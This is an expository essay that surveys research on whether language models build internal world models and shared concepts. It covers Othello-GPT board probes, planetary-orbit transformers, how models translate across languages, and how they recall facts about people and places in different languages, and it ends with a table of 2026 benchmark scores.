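In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's color. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from games played with random legal moves. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the trained network predicts a legal move in 99.94 percent of positions.

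Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small program that predicts what is on each square from the network's activations. It succeeded, but *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that such a complicated probe might have computed the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) made that less likely by showing that a much simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, can read the board. This worked when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A probe could also do fairly well from a record of who had played where, so *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with a baseline that had this information but ignored flipping. In that comparison, the evidence for a board was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

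The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to represent one disc as the opposite color. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, note that an altered board may be impossible to reach in a legal game. In those cases the network cannot have been recalling which moves usually follow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the Othello findings as striking evidence that the network maintains an internal board.

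How well an Othello network represents the board depends partly on its training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a network given "myopic" training, which adjusts the computation at each move only to improve the very next prediction. This network represented the board much less well than one trained normally. It also played worse and trained less stably, which confounds the comparison, but the result suggests that ordinary training produces a representation of the board partly because it helps with later predictions.

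Skeptics can point to a network trained on championship Othello games, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied in 2024. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that this network sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The original Othello-GPT may be more reliable because it trained on random games, which reach many strange positions that expert games do not. Even so, Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves rises to about 7 percent late in the game.

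### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a harder test, because people could predict it before they could explain it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

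They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law should have needed few examples. To find out what it had learned, Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best fitted its force predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even mention distance. A learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

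Vafa and colleagues apply the same idea to Othello. They train a network further on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the board. If the network bases its answers on the board, it should give the same answer after two different games that reach the same position, and should usually give different answers for different positions. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 on the first measure, about the same as a network without that training. On the second measure it scored 0.62, while the network without that training scored 0.84. It tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

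This result doesn't necessarily contradict the editing experiments. Editing shows what Othello-GPT uses to predict moves, while further training shows what a network relies on when it learns a new task. A network could use an internal representation of the board to predict moves and still fail to build on it when trained for a different task. That would be a weakness in a system that scientists hope will discover laws.

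In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with gravity to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it could hardly have learned a force that depends on distance.

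Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A network given the last 100 positions learned Kepler's method. Simple probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With a network given only two positions, which is all that Newton's law needs, probes could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

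The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because using many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's force law. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network with the force law would handle situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their evidence also comes from probes on a simplified version of the problem, which show that the force is present in the activations but not whether the network would apply it to a new task.

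### Changing the world and keeping the network

Brodjian and colleagues made the most direct comparison between tasks. They trained the same kind of transformer, with about 25 million weights, on different worlds and checked whether editing its activations had the same effect as making the corresponding edit in a simulator.

Edits to the network's internal board worked in standard Othello, so Brodjian and colleagues tested versions with simpler rules. In one, discs never flip and a given square always ends up with the same color, which leaves much less to keep track of. Probes could still read the board in every version, but each simplification made the edits less effective. Being able to read a board from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Easier tracking cannot fully explain the weaker edits, though, because edits also worked much worse in a version where discs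 still flip occasionally and the whole board still matters.

Their other world consists of two discs drifting across a flat space, and the network receives only a strip of pixels showing them. Probes could read the discs' positions here too, but editing along the directions the probes had found did not move the discs in the predicted image. The network seems to shift its recent images forward and make small corrections, without forming a single representation of where the discs are. However, the researchers could control the network with a second method, which translated a simulator's state directly into activations. An edit may therefore fail because the editing method is wrong.

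Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network compresses its history into something like a simulator's state when the prediction task pushes it to. When they used this idea to change the training for the drifting discs, the network's state became easier to edit. Whether a predictor contains a model of its world therefore depends on the task and the training, and researchers can measure whether it does.

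## Translation as copying words and as carrying a meaning across

Board games and planets make good test cases because researchers already know what a network would have to keep track of. Translation offers a similar test for ordinary language. When a model turns "The mill is closed" into "Le moulin est fermé", every word changes, but the French sentence describes the same mill in the same state. One possible reply to the pattern-matching objection is that a model that translates well must therefore have computed something that does not depend on the words.

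Such a computation is a representational transformation, which changes the form of a representation while keeping what it stands for fixed. In translation, the model would encode the source text into a representation that is nearly the same whatever language the text was in, then decode it into the target language. If E is the encoder for the source language s and D is the decoder for the target language t,

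translation of x = Dₜ(Eₛ(x))

where E for English gives nearly the same result on "mill" as E for Spanish gives on "molino".

But "must" is too strong in this argument. A model could hold a separate table for each pair of languages, with "molino" next to "mill" in one and "molino" next to "moulin" in another. These tables would also preserve the content, even though the languages would share nothing inside the model. For nine languages, a shared representation needs nine encoders and nine decoders, while separate tables would number 72, one for each direction, which gives some reason to expect training to favor the shared representation. Anthropic asked whether its own model has a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel or a core common to all the languages.

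Patching a model's activations can settle whether it translates by looking words up in tables or by carrying a meaning across, which good translations alone cannot do. If the model used a separate table for each pair of languages, the average of its activations for "mill" in several languages would match no entry in any table, so patching in that average should not produce the right translation. Finding separate tables would refute the claim that the model carries a meaning across, even if it translated perfectly.

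### Two ways to copy a word

Models have a simple way to repeat text from earlier in a prompt, using attention heads called token induction heads. Suppose "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model has just written another "w", these heads find the earlier "w" and raise the probability of "ax", the token that followed it. They match patterns in a very narrow sense, and they work equally well on nonsense. But they cannot turn "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because the prompt contains no English token to copy.

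Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second set of heads that copy whole words or names. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", the token heads attend to its first token, "window", while these concept induction heads attend to its last, "ane", where the model tends to gather information about the whole word. The researchers identified them by checking which heads raise the probability of a word's second token when the model is about to write the first.

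They then disabled each set in turn and gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list to complete. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect its ability to copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words with either set disabled, because the remaining set can copy them.

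Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B also began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrases in a later clause changed order. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which people with brain injuries can reach a word's meaning without its spelling or sound; one patient, for example, read "canary" as "parrot".

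The results are less clear for Pythia-6.9B, which had much less training than the other three models, and the two sets of heads are harder to separate on single-token words. Still, the results are good evidence that translation depends on something other than the mechanism that copies tokens.

Feucht and colleagues also copied the concept heads' activations from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching another group of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not which word was translated. These results don't fully rule out lookup tables, because a model that receives a Spanish word could look it up in a Spanish–Chinese table.

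### Averaging one concept over many languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, designed an experiment to rule out that possibility. They gave Llama 2 7B five prompts to translate the word for "book", one each from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the activations at the last token of that word. Then they ran a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese and replaced the activations for "lemon" with the average.

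Suppose the activations for a concept C in language ℓ are a sum of two parts, z(C) + z(ℓ). Averaging over k languages gives

z(C) + (1/k) Σ z(ℓᵢ)

so the concept comes through whole and only the language information is blurred. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a muddle of five different things, and the model should translate it worse than any one of them. In fact the model wrote the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when Dumas and colleagues patched in activations from a single prompt. Averaging several prompts in the same two languages brought no such gain. Other models gave similar results, including one with 70 billion weights. The models could even write a definition of the averaged concept, about as well as when they received the word itself.

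One of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer. In January, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this overlap in *When Meanings Meet*. They averaged over many languages but left out English and both languages of the translation they were trying to change. In their example, an Estonian prompt should produce the French word for "skirt". They average activations for "mill" from prompts that translate Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, then patch in the result. The model then writes "moulin", the French word for "mill".

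The main experiments used 398 nouns and a 1.7-billion-weight model, EuroLLM, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the patched-in concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally. A model that relied on a separate table for each language pair should have failed this test. Körner and colleagues compared whole words, whereas Dumas and colleagues had looked only at the first token, which can be right even when the word is wrong because words like "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token.

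### Opposites in Claude and whole sentences

The researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they could change the operation, the word or the language separately. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language it was using. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

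These edits worked only when the synonym features were made about four times as active as normal. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation. So the model uses much of the same machinery for the three languages, though quite a few details differ.

The researchers also measured how many features are active on both a paragraph and its translation, as a share of those active on either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs tend to share more features than the first sentences do. In unrelated paragraphs,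 the last sentences share fewer features than the first. These preliminary results are consistent with the model's representation of what a text is about becoming fuller as it processes more of the text.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied the translation of whole sentences between English and ten other languages. They gave models five example translations, but in some prompts they put these into a mixture of wrong languages, and in others they kept the right language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence. They then patched in activations from intact prompts to find which attention heads repaired each kind of damage. Fewer than 1 percent of heads mattered much, and the heads for choosing the language were mostly different from those for matching the meaning. The same heads had most of the effect in all 20 translation directions.

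When Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of about 1 percent of each type of head to a run with no instructions, one model translated about as well as it did when told to. Vectors for matching the meaning also worked when taken from one translation direction and used in another. This would be hard to explain if the model had separate machinery for each language pair. It is weaker evidence of a shared representation of content, because an average over many sentences cannot hold the content of any one of them. The vectors seem to make the model preserve the meaning, whatever it is. English was also on one side of every translation, so the experiment could not rule out that the model translates by way of English.

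### Copying comes first

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked how translation developed in a model they trained themselves. The model had 1.7 billion weights and learned from text in nine languages, half of it English. They saved a copy every 185 million tokens, 200 in all, and tested each copy on translating 100 concepts in all 72 directions between the languages.

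The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. After 9.5 billion tokens of training, it could repeat a given word 94 percent of the time. When it had to translate a word, copies made up more than half of its answers at the peak. At first it often copied a word from the examples in the prompt. Later it more often copied the word it was supposed to translate, which was still wrong but came from the right part of the prompt.

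Copying sometimes gives the right answer, as with "incorrectamente", which is the same in Spanish and Portuguese. But it can also cause errors, as when the model was given the German word "irrtümlich" (mistaken), copied the opening "irr" and completed it as the French "irréparable". At around 11 billion tokens of training, the model first translated words that share no tokens with their translations, and from then on it copied wrongly less and less. Its final accuracy was 32.1 percent.

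That figure doesn't show how well models can translate, because the training was short, the model was still improving when it ended, and the list of acceptable answers left out some valid ones. The order of events is more informative. At 8 billion tokens, someone could have concluded, largely correctly, that the model merely copied strings, but this did not remain true as training continued.

Körner and Matveev's team also built hybrids that combined the finished model's bottom and top layers with middle layers from earlier in training. A hybrid with middle layers taken after 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, reached 90 percent of the finished model's accuracy. The middle layers were therefore nearly ready well before the model as a whole could use them. The January study of EuroLLM also found signs of shared concepts early in training. The hybrids are only indirect evidence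 of such concepts, because the team did not examine whether the middle layers' activations matched across languages.

### Translations hidden in the training text

A skeptic can argue that a model needs no shared representation to translate, because it might pick up word pairs from the many translations on the web. Hotel listings, dictionaries and doctoral thesis abstracts often give the same text in two languages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) called exposure to such text "incidental bilingualism" and looked for it in the training data of PaLM, a Google model. The exposure contributed to translation ability, although the effect shrank as models grew. At 8 billion weights, it still added two or three points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a human translator's.

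*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) provides the best evidence for the skeptic. Shao, Tang and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English and one of three other European languages, with and without the documents that contained both. These documents made up only about 2 percent of the text, but removing them cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Putting back text that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

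Part of the loss came from models not treating the prompt as a request for translation. When asked for German, a model trained without bilingual documents produced it only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the ordinary model. Otherwise it mostly repeated the English. Its German was also worse. For example, it turned "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into a sentence about "his family and his wife".

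*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that when all the translated text came at the beginning of training, the model learned to translate, then completely lost the ability once that text ran out.

These results show that ordinary text in separate languages isn't enough for good translation, at least in small models, but they don't show that models learn tables. Shao and colleagues took sentences in one language and checked how often the nearest representation in the other language was the correct translation. In a middle layer, it was correct 93.7 percent of the time for the ordinary model and 92.5 percent for the one trained without bilingual documents. For single words, removing those documents lowered the figure from 68.7 to 55.1 percent, and in an earlier layer it halved the figure. So the models learned to represent a sentence and its translation similarly with hardly any translations to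 learn from, and needed translations mainly to match individual words and to switch languages at the right point. A model that relied on tables would show the opposite pattern, because tables have to start from matched words.

The comparison has its own weakness, because English, French, German and Spanish share an alphabet and many words, which may help a model line them up. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also cautions that some of the overlap between languages in models may come from surface features rather than shared meaning. Shared spelling can't explain the results for English and Chinese in Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many translations Claude trained on.

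### How neutral the shared representation is

Models train mostly on English, and earlier work by some of the same researchers as *Separating Tongue from Thought* found that the middle layers of Llama-2 favor English words before later layers switch to the output language. The representation that seems shared across languages may just be English. The model would then need only two tables for each language, one for translating words into English and one for translating them out of it. Averaging over several languages would then average copies of the same English word.

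Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, and copied activations from the English run into the other run. In certain middle layers, this often corrected the answer. Copying activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter worked less often, so the original activations carried more than the letter. The model evidently could answer the question, but failed because it had not turned the foreign-language version into the form that its later layers use best.

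But a model can form a shared representation without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature, they measured how evenly its activity was spread across languages, using

H = −Σ p(ℓ) log p(ℓ)

where p(ℓ) is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language ℓ. H is zero for a feature that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them. The features were most multilingual in the middle layers, as they were in models trained on 90 percent English. EuroLLM gives further evidence against a purely English code. When the output was Chinese or Russian, patching in a concept from an English prompt worked no better than patching in an average that contained no English.

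English still has a special place in many models. In Claude, the shared features for "large" connect more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one, which makes English the default output. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English plus one other language, and reports that the choice of second language changes how English concepts such as "wedding dress" relate to one another.

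The model's activations also continue to reflect which language the text is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged a small Llama model's activations for each of several hundred thousand sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Even in the middle layers, 98 or 99 percent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They argue that this undermines the idea of separate language-free layers.

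It does undermine that idea, but the argument from translation doesn't depend on it. A program can read the language from the sum z(C) + z(ℓ) while the concept stays the same. The argument requires a part that stays fixed across languages and affects the output, and the patching experiments found one. A bias toward English affects how well that part works for speakers of other languages, which matters a great deal to them, but it doesn't reduce that part to a set of tables.

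### Common nouns and double meanings

Both concept-averaging studies used nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used only very simple ones. They note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The nine-language study included verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and the Claude experiment used adjectives, so the finding extends beyond nouns, but it may not extend to grammatical words. Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for words like "the" remain largely specific to each language, which makes sense because languages use these words so differently.

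Rare words are a more serious exception. When Körner and colleagues patched EuroLLM with less common concepts, it gave wrong answers more often, and it almost never got some of those concepts right. In French and Spanish, the model did worse on the rarest words with patching than without it. The shared representation seems to be poorest for the concepts that appeared least often in the model's training data.

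Körner and colleagues also had native speakers check the outputs, which showed that some of the apparent improvement came from choosing another meaning or from not copying the source word, rather than from translating better. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The test expected "attorney", but the unpatched model sometimes answered "avocado", which is also a correct translation. Averaging over languages that have different words for the two meanings removes the "avocado" meaning and keeps the "lawyer" one. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English when the expected answer was "tower".

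This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but not the claim that the average is usable at all. The "avocat" case even supports the second claim, since the meaning that came through was the one common to all the languages. The checkers' other findings also support it. Wrong answers were more often near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", than complete failures like "sheep" for "aunt". There is no particular reason to expect a faulty table lookup to land on a neighboring meaning.

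### "Just a deeper pattern"

Someone could accept all this evidence and still object that a shared representation is just a deeper pattern. "Mill", "molino" and "moulin" appear in similar surroundings, near words for flour, rivers and wind, and this may well be why training gives them similar activations. Chang and colleagues saw something like it in their random tables, where fragments that behaved alike came to have nearly the same activations.

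But this reply uses "pattern" so broadly that "only pattern matching" no longer describes a limit. If a pattern can stay the same while every word changes, and can be moved from a Spanish prompt into a French answer, then a system that only matches patterns can do more than copy words.

The reply also doesn't explain where translation fails. EuroLLM translates fairly well between English and Chinese but mostly fails with Welsh, which its training data left out. A skeptic might say that models need enough evidence to connect two expressions. Experiments can test this claim, and those on small models have largely confirmed it.

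The experiments mostly follow ordinary words such as "book", "child" and "small" from one language to another. That leaves a practical gap, because a model could keep the concept of a mill fixed across languages and still lose track of which mill a text is about. Whether its representation of "mill" refers to mills is a separate question.

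## When a fact about a person or place is lost between languages

Particular people and places are a stricter test of a model than common nouns. A model that translates "skirt" as "dress" keeps much of the meaning, but one that confuses Georgia the country with Georgia the American state may get everything that follows wrong. Preserving entity identity means referring to the same person, place or thing across different names, languages or descriptions. Models can do this in one task and fail in another.

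Italians know *The Catcher in the Rye* as *Il giovane Holden* ("young Holden"). A model may recognize that both titles belong to one novel, yet translate the English title word by word and produce an Italian title that no book has. A model that translates the title correctly may still fail to answer a question about the novel in Italian if it learned the answer from English text. Most of the trouble is in recalling in one language a fact learned in another.

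### Telling one Georgia from the other

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition within English on five models released between 2019 and 2024, using sentences in which the people, places and organizations were labeled. When a model reaches "Georgia", it has not yet processed the rest of the sentence, so the researchers gave it each sentence twice and recorded the activations at the mention in the second copy. They then measured how well the mentions of each entity clustered apart from those of other entities, on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

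The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names. In Llama-2 7B, the representations of the two Georgias overlap at first, but context separates them by layer 8. On entities with several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, and they did worse when the names had little in common. For names as different as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which belong to the same basketball team, Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

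These scores may be inflated, because Sakata and colleagues compressed the activations to 20 numbers with a method that uses the correct labels to choose the most useful directions. Like the Othello probes, the scores show that the information is present but not that the models rely on it. But the models also predicted words better when they separated entities well, so they probably use the information to some extent.

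### Translating a name and recalling a fact

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, compared translation with recall in 12 models of up to 13 billion weights. They asked each model about 2,619 facts, such as the capital of France, in 17 languages. They also showed it three examples and asked it to translate the names involved. They counted a fact as aligned between two languages if the model could translate either the subject ("France") or the answer ("Paris") in at least one direction.

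By this lenient measure, the largest Gemma model aligned nearly every fact and Llama 8B aligned 99 percent. But Gemma answered the question correctly in both languages only 64 percent of the time, and Llama only 60 percent. When a model failed to align a fact, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10 percent of the time. Being able to translate the names therefore looks close to necessary for consistent recall but is far from sufficient.

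This is only a correlation, and both failures might occur because the name is rare, since rare names are hard to translate and few texts state facts about the people or places they name. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by testing two remedies. They either replaced the subject with its English name or added the English name in parentheses, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". Adding the name worked better, raising recall from 43 to 56 percent in OLMo 13B, a model trained mainly on English, but only from 73 to 76 percent in the largest Gemma. So an unrecognized name causes some of the failures, especially in models trained on little text in other languages, but most failures in the better multilingual models have another cause.

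### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. This is common knowledge on the German web, but only the German Wikipedia had an article on Meister when Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built a test from such cases. They looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, had Gemini write a question about each, and had people check the questions and their translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. It depends on a model having seen little about a subject in any language whose Wikipedia has no article on it. This is plausible for most of these subjects, but nobody can check it without the training data.

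Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model at the time, answered correctly in both a fact's home language and another language about 42 percent of the time. When it got a fact right in the home language, it also got it right in another language 65 percent of the time. Google Research's blog post about the test, *ECLeKTic*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 52.6 percent on the first measure.

Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts much better between languages that share a script. It transferred 23.5 percent of facts from Portuguese to Japanese and all of them from German to Indonesian, though the test has only 16 German questions. Transfer also depended on direction, with facts from Hindi reaching other languages 79 percent of the time on average and facts from other languages reaching Hindi only 60 percent of the time. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026), a newer test in five languages, also found that transfer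 often works better in one direction than the other, and that the gains shrink as models get larger.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash different amounts of help. Without any, it answered 34.5 percent of the questions correctly in both languages. Naming the language the fact came from raised this to 41.4 percent, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4 percent. When the prompt included the original passage, untranslated, the model reached 94.3 percent. It could carry a fact from one language to another very well if the fact was in the prompt, but it often failed to retrieve the fact from its weights.

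### Invented biographies in two languages

Nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemini was trained on. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, avoided this problem by inventing all the facts and two languages. They made up about 1,000 people, each with a year and city of birth and of death. Each language was a small set of sentence patterns built from random words. The two languages shared no words except the names, years and cities.

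In the strictest version, each event appeared in only one language. If the birth of "Alice Brown" appeared in the first language, a model would see several phrasings of it in that language and none in the second. The models had about two million weights. After training, most could complete a new phrasing of an event in the same language almost perfectly, so they had learned more than the exact sentences.

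Blum and colleagues then asked the models about the same events in the other language. The models could get 99 percent of birth years right but only 55 percent of death years and about 9 percent of cities. They had no names to translate, since "Alice Brown" and "Berlin" look the same in both languages. They had learned where she was born but usually couldn't name the city when the words around her name were in the other language.

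The models succeeded with birth years even though no event linked the two languages, so these answers lie outside coverage in Chang and colleagues' sense. The models' early representations suggest why. They first grouped sentences in both languages by the kind of answer required, with cities near cities and years near years. If nothing later separates the languages, a fact learned in one is available in the other.

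### When the language is a clue to the answer

In Blum and colleagues' account, the languages separate when two things are true: the language of a sentence is easy to detect, and it helps to predict the answer. Mutual information measures how much it helps:

I(A; L) = H(A) − H(A | L)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer A, and H(A | L) is what remains once the language L is known.

Chance alone makes this number positive, and probably larger for cities than for years. With 1,000 people and 100 cities, each city has about ten births. If each birth is assigned to one of the two languages at random, about a third of cities will be split 7 to 3 or more unevenly. The 20 birth years have about 50 births each, so each year has a less than 1% chance of a split at least that uneven.

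Suppose seven of the ten people born in Bern appear in the first language. Before a model has learned who was born where, it can lower its training penalty slightly by favoring Bern whenever it sees the first language. It can learn this clue almost immediately, but it takes much longer to learn where 1,000 people were born. So the model builds the language into its representation of the question. When it later learns Alice Brown's birthplace, it connects the city to her name in that language. The same question in the other language produces a different representation, so the model doesn't find the answer.

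Blum and colleagues tested both conditions. They added new people to the data, each in only one language, to either even out or widen the differences in how often each city appeared in the two languages. Transfer was worst when the differences were widened. To change how easy the languages were to detect, they had models read letter by letter and wrote either both languages in lower case or one in capitals. Transfer was better when both were in lower case. Neither ten times as much training nor ten times as many events helped.

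Describing some events in both languages helped. One model trained with 30 percent of events in both languages transferred everything, while another trained with 8 percent transferred poorly. In the model with 8 percent, the languages separated early in training and were still separate at the end.

The models that failed and those that succeeded had the same design and learned about the same people. Whether they could still give a person's birthplace when the language changed depended on how the training data spread the facts between languages. The failure therefore does not show a limit on everything that learns from statistical patterns, though critics of language models could fairly say that a superficial pattern got in the way of a more useful one.

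The invented languages are much simpler than real ones, and the evidence from a full-size model is weaker. Blum and colleagues compared how similar a model's representations of a fact are across languages with how similar they are within one. In the tiny models, the ratio of the two had a correlation of 0.97 with successful transfer. In Gemma 2 2B, it was higher for a fact that transferred than for one that didn't about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

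In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with real text. They trained a small English-language model further on Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of their 500 test facts. The model had to pick the right answer from five plausible ones, such as the cities where Albert Einstein might have died. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Iranian subjects hardly transferred at all, because most of those subjects are rare in English text. Facts about the few that are common there transferred better.

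Deleting those sentences also removed the subjects' names in Persian script, so the test combines recognizing a name with recalling a fact about it. The model had only 572 million weights, and larger ones may do better. But the results suggest that a fact needs strong support in the first language before it has much chance of reaching a second.

### Scattered answers

A model may also have the fact in both languages but be less confident of it in one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organization Kreeda Bharti was established. Only the Hindi Wikipedia had an article about it. The model gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew. Its answers in languages other than Hindi averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. If it had failed to recognize the name or had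 no access to the fact, its guesses could have fallen almost anywhere in history.

Piratla and colleagues propose that both languages usually favor the same answer, but that the second spreads its probability more evenly. In their model, this amounts to

p₂(a) ∝ p₁(a)^γ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of answer a in the two languages and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in Hindi, and γ is 0.5. In Hebrew, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If the model is 99 percent sure in Hindi, it will be about 91 percent sure in Hebrew, so the gap should shrink for facts a model is very confident about. Piratla and colleagues found that it did.

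They also had each model answer ten times in each language and combined the answers. Combining should bring the answers in the two languages closer together if the model favors the same answer in both, and drive them further apart if it doesn't. In tests of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the answers came closer together, and Piratla and colleagues estimate that models favor the same answer in both languages for about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions. Methods based on this idea raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

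The estimate of 90 percent may be too high. They averaged the answers from all 11 other languages before comparing them with the home language, so an error in one language could cancel an opposite error in another. They also compared free-text answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which might count two similar but different names as a match. Still, their results make it unlikely that large models usually store a fact in one language and can't access it in the others. Blum and colleagues' models came close to doing that with cities. Large models may differ because they are trained on the whole web and have often seen at least the name in several languages.

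The language a model reasons in also matters, so random scatter doesn't explain everything. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) found that letting models reason in the language of the question raised their ECLeKTic scores by 6 percentage points. Prompting them to consider where the fact came from, and then choose a language to reason in, raised the scores by 15 points with the same compute. The weights had not changed, so the models must already have contained many of these facts.

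Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for where models store such facts. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. One of these models, GLM-4.5-Air, answered 9 of 383 ECLeKTic questions correctly in all 12 languages, 172 in none and 202 in only some. For questions with mixed results, Bandarkar and colleagues identified the experts that were more active in the languages where a model succeeded. Disabling about 20 of the roughly 6,000 experts removed the correct answer in more than 40 percent of cases. This suggests that a model often uses the same stored fact in the languages where it succeeds, and fails to retrieve it in the others. In the remaining cases the model still answered correctly, probably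 because the models store facts in more than one place.

How reliably a model recalls a fact about a person or place can vary by language. It might recall the same fact consistently in German, half the time in Italian, and in Korean only if it reasons in another language first.

### Scores in 2026

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (June 2026), Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues tested 20 models on ECLeKTic, asking each question ten times in every language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the home language and in other languages, followed by two measures of transfer.

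| Model | Home language | Other languages | Transfer score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
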